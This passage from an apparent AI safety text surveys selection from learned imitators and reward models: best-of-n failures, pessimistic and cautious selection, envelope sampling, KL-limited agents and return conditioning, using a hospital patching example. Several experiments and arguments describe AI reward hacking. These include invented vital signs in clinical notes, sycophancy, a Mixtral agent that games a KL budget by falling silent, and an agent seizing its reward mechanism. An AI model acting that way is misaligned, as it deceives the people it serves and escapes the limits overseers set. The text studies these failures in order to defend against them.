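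The probability that the winner is unsafe approaches 1 as $n$ grows if some threshold rises with $n$ such that the expected number of safe drafts scoring above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without bound. This happens, for instance, when the score's errors have normal tails that are wider for unsafe drafts than for safe ones. As long as true quality has a limited range, it happens however rarely unsafe drafts pass the filter and however much better the safe ones really are.

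The simplest case has only two possible outputs, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe one has probability $\varepsilon$, just passes the filter and scores slightly higher than the safe one, so it is selected whenever it appears among the $n$ drafts. This happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000, that is 63 per cent with 1,000 drafts and 95 per cent with 3,000. The filter and the score are both very accurate on average, since their root-mean-square errors are proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller reduces these errors, but the unsafe output is still likely to be selected once someone draws about $1/\varepsilon$ drafts.

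The probability in this example is the ceiling for best-of-$n$, with $\varepsilon$ as the probability of harm. The result shows that a filter's average accuracy is no reason to expect a probability below that ceiling, but not that filtering and ranking can push the probability above it.

A simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows how strongly the tails of the score's errors affect whether the winning draft is safe. Of all drafts, 39 per cent are safe and pass the filter, 1 per cent are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. Safe drafts have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the score's errors are five times as wide for the unsafe ones. With a single draft, 2.3 per cent of the outputs that pass are unsafe. With 8,192 drafts, 99.96 per cent of the winners are unsafe, and the average true reward has fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. If the errors are equally wide for both kinds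 and the filter still passes the same share of unsafe drafts, unsafe winners disappear by 32 drafts.

### What happened with language models

The researchers then tested real filters and reward models on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, generated 256 responses to each prompt. Either Llama Guard or ShieldGemma filtered the responses, and a reward model, either Beaver or Skywork, ranked those that passed. The researchers used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project to determine which responses were unsafe.

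| Filter and reward model | Responses | Unsafe winner | Only unsafe ones passed | Unsafe one outranked the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, either reward model | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

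The percentages exclude cases in which no response passed the filter. The last two columns split the unsafe winners by cause and add up to the total, apart from rounding. With more responses, a safe one is nearly always available, so the failures with Beaver come almost entirely from ranking an unsafe response above a safe one. Replacing Beaver with Skywork reversed the trend, although the responses, filter and safety labels stayed the same. The reward model affected safety more here than the number of responses did.

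With Beaver, unsafe winners became about one and a half times as common, a far smaller increase than the cap for 256 responses allows. The prompts asked for harmful content and the model often supplied it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a harm that appears once in a million outputs. The HarmBench classifier is itself a proxy. If the ranking also favours unsafe responses that the classifier wrongly marks as safe, the true rates are higher than the table shows.

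### Limiting how far selection can go

One family of remedies accepts that the score is wrong and restricts how much the selection may rely on it. Suppose tests on ordinary outputs show that the score's root-mean-square error is $e$. After selection, the average error can be at most

$$e\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the reference distribution. For best-of-$n$ the quantity under the root is about $n/2$. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and $e$ at 0.1, keeping the best of 200 drafts permits an average error of 1.0, the whole scale. A procedure with a chi-squared divergence of 4 permits only 0.22, however many drafts it uses.

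*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), by Audrey Huang and colleagues, builds a selection rule on this idea. It proves that best-of-$n$ suffers from over-optimisation at large $n$ when the score has a fixed average error. Its alternative maximises the score minus a penalty on chi-squared, which leads to the graded rule from the discussion of quantilizers. Researchers call such rules *pessimistic* because they allow for the possibility that an unusually high score is a mistake. The guarantee requires the score to be accurate on average over the reference distribution, and it doesn't weaken as $n$ grows. Yu and colleagues write that the rule stops performance from falling but is too conservative in practice, seldom doing better than best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$.

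Wachi and colleagues apply the same rule to the drafts that pass a safety filter. They clip the scores to a range of width $R$ and choose a penalty strength $\beta$. Their proof shows that selection can make no draft more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as it was after filtering. In their simulation $R$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 1, so the cap is 5, and 2.5 per cent of the drafts that pass are unsafe. The cap guarantees that at most 12.5 per cent of the selected drafts are unsafe, for any $n$. The paper's stated bound, which uses chi-squared, allows 34 per cent. The measured share of unsafe drafts was between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent for every $n$ up to 8,192. It reached 15 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.02, which restricts the selection much less.

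No such rule can guarantee an unsafe rate below 2.5 per cent, which is the share of unsafe drafts among those that passed the filter. With an extremely strong penalty, the rule picks at random among those drafts, so it picks an unsafe one 2.5 per cent of the time. Restricting selection limits how much more likely the unsafe drafts become, but identifying them requires a better filter.

Restricting selection can even make responses less safe. With Skywork as the reward model, best-of-256 returned unsafe responses 6.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for the restricted rule. Skywork tended to rank unsafe responses below safe ones, and the restriction weakened the effect of that ranking. It would also weaken the effect of a reward model that favoured unsafe responses, so it is useful as insurance when a user doesn't know which kind they have.

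### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues use a method called *caution*, which penalises individual outputs instead of the whole distribution. They assume that a reward model is reliable on typical responses but not on unusual ones.

1. They take the internal representation that the reward model computes for a response, partway through the network.
2. They train a small second network to predict this representation from the response, using only typical responses.
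3. For each new response, they measure the second network's prediction error, which tends to be large when the response is unlike the training examples.
4. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and pick the response with the highest result.

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, drawing up to 512 responses per problem. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on two harder sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $n$ and at $n = 512$.

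| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution removes most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical response. This suggests that caution works partly by avoiding the reward model. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. Caution moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format. Typicality is a good guide on this task because a typical answer to a school problem follows the format and is often right.

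There is less evidence that caution improves safety. The paper proves an advantage over best-of-$n$ only in a simplified linear setting, and its experiments cover reasoning problems, although its authors expect the results to carry over. Caution should help against patches that look strange, but not much against a patch that deletes the records through one mistyped folder name and otherwise resembles the engineer's ordinary work. It also doesn't lower the cap, because it still returns the highest-scoring of the $n$ drafts.

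### Checking the outputs that selection favours

A third approach is to find and correct the score's errors. Experts can examine only a few outputs, and a random sample will rarely include the ones the score overrates. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose *envelope sampling*, a way to choose better examples for them to examine. The researchers apply it to training in which a language model judges another model's outputs.

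They start from a model already optimised for the flawed judge, because the judge often misjudges that model's outputs. They draw samples from this model, favouring the less likely ones, and experts label them. They then use the labels to revise the judge, and train the original model against the revised version. The method is named after the *envelope* of a set of possible judges, which gives each output the highest probability it would have after training against any judge in the set. They show that sampling in proportion to the envelope minimises a worst-case density ratio, and with it an upper bound on how much true reward can be lost by using the flawed judge. This result requires the true reward and the revised judge to both lie within a set distance of the current judge, which they concede one usually can't verify.

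In one experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, and a judge rewarded complete documentation. This created an incentive to invent vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Before training, 1.6 per cent of notes contained three or more invented values. The researchers revised the judge using just eight labelled notes. When those eight notes came from the original model, the share rose to 19.8 per cent after training, and rated quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0 per cent, and rated quality rose slightly, to 0.658. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, supplied the labels and the ratings.

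A more controlled experiment tested *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Optimising for a judge that scored agreement highly raised the model's error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. The rate was still above 33 per cent after 256 labels on ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1 per cent after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Labelling both possible answers to every question took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

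The hospital could use a simple version of this idea by having the engineer review the winners of its selection instead of random drafts. Suppose it keeps the best of 100 drafts and wants to be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the patches it installs are harmful. If the engineer reviews random drafts and relies on the ceiling, she needs about 30,000 clean ones, as for a quantilizer that draws from the top hundredth. If she reviews winners, she needs about 300 clean ones. Any harmful patches she finds among the winners are ones the score overrates, so the hospital can use them to repair the score. Dandapanthula and colleagues warn that labelling outputs straight from the optimised model can fall short when a judge overrates several kinds of bad output to different degrees. The hospital should therefore review a fresh set of winners after each repair, and whenever someone changes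 the score or the number of drafts.

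## Selecting from a learned imitator instead of the human

So far, we have taken the reference distribution from an ideal imitator that reproduces the engineer exactly. A real one learns from a limited number of her patches and gets some probabilities wrong. We therefore need three distributions: $D$, the engineer's own; $Q$, the learned imitator's, from which the hospital draws its drafts; and $P$, the distribution of the patches it installs after selection. The ceilings on harm all come from comparing $P$ with $Q$. But we originally trusted the system because a careful engineer doesn't do terrible things, which is a fact about $D$.

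When a harm is common enough to measure, the hospital can ignore $D$ and estimate $\delta$ from the imitator's drafts. That estimate already includes the effect of learning errors, so the earlier ceilings still hold. The hospital can't do this for a harm that occurs once in a million drafts, or for fault reports unlike any it has received. In those cases its main evidence of safety is what it knows about the engineer, so it needs to know how far $P$ is from $D$.

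### Two small distances and an infinite one

Training makes $\mathrm{KL}(D\|Q)$ small, and cautious selection keeps $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ small, but $P$ can still be far from $D$ because KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance. Suppose the engineer would never delete the backups, while the imitator does so in 1 draft in 1,000. Then $\mathrm{KL}(D\|Q)$ is $\ln(1/0.999)$, or about 0.001 nats. If the hospital installs the first draft without selecting, $P$ equals $Q$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is zero. But $\mathrm{KL}(P\|D)$ is infinite, because $P$ gives some probability to deleting the backups and $D$ gives none. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the first two divergences can be as small as we like while the third is infinite.

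Capping the density ratio between the imitator and the engineer would solve the problem, because caps multiply. If no patch were more than twice as likely under $Q$ as under $D$, selecting from $Q$ with a cap of 10 would make each patch at most 20 times as likely as it is under $D$. Predictive training doesn't provide such a cap, and the hospital can't easily train for one.

To estimate $\mathrm{KL}(D\|Q)$, a program needs samples of what the engineer wrote, and the hospital has years of them. To estimate $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|D)$, it needs the probability that she would have written a patch the imitator made up, which nobody knows. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) measures the divergence from expert to learner for this reason. When the demonstrator is another model, a program can read its probabilities directly, and *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses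 training with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|D)$. The divergence over a sequence of decisions is then the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the *learner* gets into. The analysis assumes that this total is finite, so it doesn't cover a learner that sometimes does what the demonstrator never would.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the divergence from imitator to expert for a simple imitator that handles each situation separately. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times the situation appears in the data, so it is loosest in rare situations, where the hospital most needs it. The imitator mixes a fallback distribution into its predictions, and the proof requires the fallback's divergence from the expert to be finite, so the bound fails if the fallback includes an act that the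 expert never takes.

### How conditioning magnifies a learning error

Suppose that training has gone well and $\mathrm{KL}(D\|Q)$ is only $\varepsilon$. The chain rule for KL divergence splits this into an error about which contexts arise and an error about what the engineer does in each:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|Q)=\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{contexts}}\|Q_{\text{contexts}})+\sum_c D(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

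No term is negative, so none can exceed $\varepsilon$. For a context that has probability $p$ under the engineer,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(D(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid c)\big)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

A context can be an unusual fault report or the fact that the patch succeeded. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 nats and $p$ at 1 in 1,000, the error after conditioning can reach 10 nats. This happens if the imitator succeeds exactly as often as the engineer, but only 1 in 22,000 of its successful patches is of a kind she would write. Correcting this error would improve the imitator's average prediction by only 0.01 nats, so training does little to remove it.

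A second example uses *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The engineer meets a very demanding target for speed once in 1,000 tries, and the imitator differs from her by 0.01 in total variation. That difference could consist entirely of fast patches that she would never write:

| | Engineer | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
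| Misses the target | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Meets it as she would | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Meets it in a way she never would | 0 | 0.010 |

If the hospital keeps only the patches that meet the target, 91 per cent of them (0.010 out of 0.011) are artefacts of the imitator's errors. The imitator is still excellent by the usual standard, since $\mathrm{KL}(D\|Q)$ is 0.01 nats before conditioning. Conditioning raises the divergence to $\ln 11$, or 2.40 nats, about 240 times as much.

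In general, a total variation distance of $t$ allows artefacts to make up $t/(p+t)$ of the apparent successes if the imitator keeps all the genuine ones. The next table shows how both kinds of magnification depend on the engineer's success rate.

| Engineer's rate of success | Highest KL after conditioning, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Possible share of artefacts, $t=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 nats | 9% |
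| 1 in 100 | 1 nat | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 nats | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 nats | 99.99% |

All of this can happen even when the score is accurate. The artefacts may really be fast, and some may be good patches, but the engineer's record is not evidence about them because she would never have written them.

The hospital might notice that the imitator meets the target 11 times as often as the engineer. That gap is a reason for suspicion, though a learner with no other information about the task might attribute it to skill. A matching success rate doesn't prove that the imitator is safe, since the two rates were identical in the 10-nat example.

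These are worst cases. If the imitator's mistaken patches were no more likely to be fast than its others, artefacts would make up only about 1 per cent of the successes. But 0.01 nats is a very small error for a whole patch, averaging 0.00001 nats per token if the patch is 1,000 tokens long. The hospital also cannot work out the error from the training loss, which is the sum of $\mathrm{KL}(D\|Q)$ and the engineer's own unpredictability, because nobody knows how large the second part is.

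So the danger depends on whether selection favors the outputs on which the imitator errs. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* gives a reason to expect that it does.

### Why a Bayesian imitator doesn't rule out inhuman behaviour

The paper considers an idealised imitator that averages the predictions of every computer program. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, and Bayes' rule raises the weights of the programs that predict the demonstrator well. This method, *Solomonoff induction*, is impossible to run exactly, but it represents extremely careful prediction that rules out no program in advance. A second program, the agent, maximises a reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a limit.

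Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the hospital's main data centre going offline. For every program that models the engineer, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until $E$ and afterwards predicts that she will do whatever earns the most reward. If the addition takes $\Delta$ bits, the longer program starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so data from before $E$ cannot change that ratio.

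When $E$ does happen, programs of the second kind hold at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability it has under the reward-maximising policy $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|Q)\le\Delta\ln 2.$$

This inequality doesn't depend on the engineer's character. Even if she would certainly never act like $\pi^*$, the imitator has no data on her in this situation, so it can't rule out that she would.

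The theorem also specifies what $\Delta$ consists of. Write $K(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that computes $x$. For any target value $v$ below the best achievable expected reward, some policy exceeds $v$, and for that policy

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d.$$

Here $U$ is the reward function, $\xi$ is the probability the Bayesian predictor assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the code that searches for good actions. (The paper states the KL limit as $\Delta/\log 2$, but its proof supports the tighter $\Delta\ln 2$.) The limit covers the rest of the agent's life, however long. A program that adds up the rewards is very short, and a simple $E$ is short too. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that could earn the maximum reward forever by taking control of the mechanism that issues it.

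The agent doesn't need $E$ to happen soon. Imitating the engineer uses none of its KL allowance, so it can do that until an opportunity comes and then use the whole allowance.

The paper gives no value for $\Delta$, so it is hard to judge how tight a limit would have to be. If $\Delta$ were 200 bits, a policy that adopts $\pi^*$ would have a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 139 nats. Conditioning 100 patches on 1-in-10 successes already produces 230 nats. A policy that adopts $\pi^*$ only one time in a hundred would need just 1.3 nats. A cap on the density ratio again protects better than a limit on KL. A cap of a million over the whole year would keep the probability of adopting $\pi^*$ negligible, provided that the imitator gives such behaviour little more than the guaranteed minimum probability of $2^{-200}$.

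A limit on total variation would be worse than either, even around a perfect imitator. Moving 1 per cent of the probability onto an action adds 0.01 to the total variation, whether the action was common or unheard of. The paper proves that a reward-maximiser under such a limit therefore makes only the actions with the highest expected reward more likely.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of patches the hospital collects from the engineer doesn't appear in the theorem. More patches reduce the problem only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they occur, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe and $K(E)$ is larger.

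The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the clock reaches step $T$". Some large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, "10 to the power 100" takes hardly more symbols to write than "10 to the power 6". An imitator that has watched for $10^{100}$ steps instead of a million can therefore still encounter simple events it has never seen.

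This proposition counts events at any future date, and the simplest of these may occur long after any real system has stopped running, which makes it less alarming. The comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive, because the cars keep encountering road conditions that their developers' enormous datasets never included.

In an unfamiliar situation, an agent can often predict rewards more reliably than the imitator can predict behaviour, although sometimes the two are equally hard. Checkmate wins the game even in a position that nobody has ever reached, and the hospital's test program will still report a response time after the data centre fails.

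### An experiment with a language model

The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. They set up a conversation in which Mixtral wrote a student's lines and an agent based on Mixtral wrote a teacher's. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

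The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. They had first tried the usual per-token penalty, but once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. So they built the limit into the network and raised the budget gradually during training. They ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

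With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student tends not to reply when the teacher is silent, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these empty exchanges into the episode. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none, because Mixtral predicts that a teacher who has said nothing several times will go on saying nothing. With 10 nats, the agent used its budget on the same strategy but couldn't always carry it out.

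The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The less optimised teacher usually won:

| Comparison | Less optimised one judged better | Less optimised one judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

They also doubled the episode length while keeping the total KL budget the same, which halved the divergence per token. Empty responses stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A small KL divergence per token is therefore not reassuring in a long conversation, and the paper recommends that developers track the total.

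The experiment clearly shows that an agent can diverge from an imitator once to redirect its predictions, then behave strangely with almost no further divergence. It is weaker evidence that the imitator predicted people inaccurately. Cohen and colleagues argue that repeated silence surely occurs in fewer than 1 in 22,000 (about $e^{-10}$) of the human conversations in the training data, so the 10-nat agent must be more than 10 nats from the humans. That inference holds if the agent is silent in nearly every conversation, but if it is silent in only half of them, silent human teachers would have to be rarer than about 1 in 2 billion. Nobody checked how often such silence occurs in the training data. Cohen and colleagues also concede that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple.

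### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to replace the Bayesian average with the learner from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, which uses the lowest probability from its leading models and otherwise asks for help. Call its probabilities $Q_\alpha$. As long as the true model stays among the leading ones, they never exceed the engineer's own, so $P(x)/Q_\alpha(x)$ is at least $P(x)/D(x)$. Averaging the logarithms gives

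$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|D)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_\alpha).$$

This solves the problem of direction, because any KL limit around the cautious imitator is also a limit around the engineer herself. The same is true of the density ratio cap. If selection makes no patch more than ten times as likely as $Q_\alpha$ does, harm is at most ten times the engineer's own rate. The paper describes the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

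The drawback is that $Q_\alpha$ sums to less than one. If the imitator would ask for help with probability $\theta$, a system that never asks is at least $\ln(1/(1-\theta))$ nats from $Q_\alpha$. This minimum is 0.1 nats when $\theta$ is 10 per cent and 2.3 nats when it is 90 per cent. If no action has positive probability under all the leading models, the system cannot act within any finite limit and has to stop and ask. The paper suggests giving zero reward to interrupted work, so that the agent acts whenever its limit allows.

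As a practical substitute for this learner, developers could train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant hypothesis about the demonstrator. Networks trained on the same data may well share a mistake, and using the lowest probability offers no protection if they are all equally mistaken.

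The remedy is also open to Christiano's objection that the learner may have to ask too often. In the same discussion, under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter sketched a rule that requires fewer questions. It assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, that each decision has two options, and that someone can put an upper limit $m$ on the total prior weight of harmful models and a lower limit $w$ on the weight of the true one. The imitator discards every model whose weight is below $w$ and adds up the weights of the remaining models behind each option. It acts only if one option leads by more than $m$ or no remaining model supports the other; otherwise it asks. Harmful models can't produce a lead that large by themselves. Early questions each eliminate about half of the remaining weight, and later ones each eliminate at least one model, so the total number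 of questions is roughly $\ln(1/m)+m/w$.

If the harmful models together have a thousand times the weight of the true one, the imitator makes on the order of a thousand queries, which a hospital could manage. One respondent accepted the sketch but thought the ratio might well be $2^{100}$ or more. They also pointed out that efficient learning methods probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, so running every rival hypothesis could multiply the computation for each decision by the same ratio. Finally, they questioned whether deferring is always safe, since many systems might stop and wait at once.

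The remedy also limits what the system can achieve, because the system can select only among things the engineer might do. A cure for a disease may need steps no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is decently superhuman without being catastrophic.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the open-mindedness that causes the trouble as a safeguard. Their agent maximises reward directly, and hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward is too low. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a terrible reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar behaviour to be safe. When something unprecedented happens, though, it can't exclude simple programs in which that event leads to a reward of $-L$ forever. If those programs have a weight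 of 1 in 1,000 and $L$ is 2,000, the agent's expected reward is at most $1-2{,}001/1{,}000$, which is just below $-1$, the threshold for calling the mentor.

The paper proves that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. It also proves that the agent never triggers an event $E$ before a mentor does, provided that $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$ for some constant $C$. Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$, which also doubles the paper's upper limit on how often the agent defers for safety. If the mentors are short programs, the result extends to every action that no mentor would take, which matches the guarantee of the cautious imitator. A human engineer is not a short program, so the required $L$ for her would be astronomically large.

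This agent isn't computable either, and it treats good surprises like bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint, and that a mentor who later took over might be unable to stop the successor.

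## Training on successful episodes and asking for high returns

The hospital can select once, during training, instead of drawing and discarding drafts for every fault report. It records many *episodes*, each running from a fault report to the measured result, keeps those that ended in success, and trains the imitator to predict what the engineer did in them. This is called *success conditioning*. The model acts as she would have acted, given that things turned out well. Russo lists the Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 among the language models trained this way.

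*Return conditioning* keeps all the episodes and labels each with its *return*, the total reward it earned. The model learns to predict the engineer's action from the situation and the return together. The user then specifies a high return, and the model does what she tended to do in episodes that earned it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2019 and called it "upside-down reinforcement learning" because the reward becomes an input instead of something to maximise. The Decision Transformer (2021) uses the same kind of network as language models. The user sets a target return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives, so the model always receives the amount still to be earned.

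Both methods rely on the same formula. Let $\pi^d(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the engineer takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $G$ be the outcome someone asks for. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned model takes the action with probability

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\pi^d(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(G\mid s,a)}{P(G\mid s)}.$$

This describes training on filtered successes if $G$ is "the episode succeeded", and return conditioning if $G$ is "the return was 80". In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) also compare return conditioning with imitating only the highest-scoring few per cent of episodes, and prove nearly the same guarantees for both. The main difference is that return conditioning can also learn from the poor episodes, which filtering discards.

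Suppose the engineer chooses among three kinds of repair, and whether a repair halves the response time depends partly on how busy the system is that week.

| Repair | Engineer's choice | Chance of success | Choice after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Rewrite a query | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Add an index | 10% | 40% | 40% |

She succeeds 10 per cent of the time overall. Adding an index is four times as likely to succeed as her average repair, so the conditioned model adds one four times as often as she does. The model succeeds 20.5 per cent of the time. Every patch the hospital kept when it filtered finished drafts was a success, but the model does worse than that because it has to choose a repair before anyone knows whether it will work.

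### Conditioning selects luck as well as skill

An episode can succeed because the engineer acted well or because the system happened to be quiet. Filtering keeps both kinds of episode, but the model can copy only the actions. As Russo puts it, the trained policy "cannot re-create the luck". The distinction disappears when nothing outside the model is random, as in plain text generation, where each new word is added to the text so far.

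*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a gamble. One action pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. The other always pays 10. Suppose the demonstrator takes each action half the time and so earns 5.5 on average. A user who asks for a return of 100 gets a model that always gambles, because only the gamble has ever paid 100. The model earns 1 on average, less than the demonstrator and far less than the user asked for.

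Asking for 10 would have solved this, but the user would have had to know that the 100s were luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which no target works. A good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the demonstrator takes it in only 10 per cent of episodes. In the rest, she takes an action that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Each action therefore accounts for 9 successes in every 100 episodes, so a model conditioned on success chooses each equally often. It succeeds 50 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the demonstrator and 90 per cent for always taking the good action.

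Yang and colleagues try to remove luck from the condition. They condition their model on a summary of what happens later in the episode, and train it under the constraint that, once the past and the current action are known, the summary adds no information about the next reward or the next situation. The summary can therefore record that the demonstrator chose a gamble but not whether it succeeded. To use the model, a program draws many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and conditions the model on the one with the highest estimate. They prove that the model's average return then equals the program's estimate, provided that the constraint holds exactly, the data match the real environment and training leaves no errors.

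With 1,000 recorded choices between two actions like the good and the usual one above, their method came close to the best possible result, while return conditioning chose each action about half the time. But their method also moved further from the demonstrator, because always taking the good action means taking it ten times as often as the demonstrator did, compared with five times as often for return conditioning. So removing luck gives the user a realistic estimate of the return, but it doesn't keep the model close to the human, and the model will learn to take a harmful action if that action really does raise the return.

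### When a high target works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues state conditions under which a return-conditioned model earns roughly what the user asks for:

1. The target return occurs in the data, with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting point.
2. The world is nearly deterministic, so that each action has its usual result except with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
3. The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

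If an episode has $H$ steps and each pays at most 1, the model's average return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2.$$

With ten steps, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000 and a target that 1 in 100 episodes reaches, the shortfall is at most about 1 out of a possible 10. If only 1 in 10,000 episodes reaches the target, the limit rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10. Episodes that reach a rarer target are more likely to have done so because of an unusual event, so the same guarantee requires a more predictable world.

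Even in a deterministic world, the data may contain too few good episodes. In one of the researchers' examples, the better opening move usually leads nowhere because the demonstrator seldom follows it up. The worse move is therefore more common among episodes with ordinary returns. The better move is more common only among episodes with very high returns, and collecting enough of those takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, or ten billion for 20 steps. The researchers found the same weakness in a simulation where a point moves around a plane, earning 1 inside a central goal and losing 1 in a ring around it. In the recorded data, the point drifted randomly and spent more time in the ring than in the goal. Return-conditioned networks trained on this data never achieved a positive return.

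### Asking for more than the data contain

Users are often most interested in returns that nobody has achieved. For such a return, both probabilities in the formula are zero, so the formula is undefined. The model's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises, and the demonstrator's record no longer limits it. In the terms used earlier, the success event has probability $p = 0$, so both $1/p$ and $\ln(1/p)$ are infinite.

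Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with the Decision Transformer and a simpler network, RvS, on simulated walking robots. When most of the recorded episodes were poor, RvS's returns followed the target up to about the best return in the data, then fell sharply for higher targets. The Decision Transformer kept performing well, apparently because it ignored the impossible target. It receives the target as a separate item in its input and can learn to give that item no weight. When the researchers prevented this by merging the target with the description of the robot's state, its performance also collapsed at high targets.

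Their remedy gives the better episodes more weight in training and teaches the model what to do with an excessive target. It does the second by raising the stated return of high-return episodes above anything in the data, while still training the model to reproduce the original actions. When asked for an impossible return, the model then does roughly what the demonstrator did in her best episodes. The remedy raised the scores of RvS by 18 per cent and those of the Decision Transformer by 8 per cent. It is a sensible way for the hospital to handle a target that nobody can meet, although the experiments measured only how well the robots walked.

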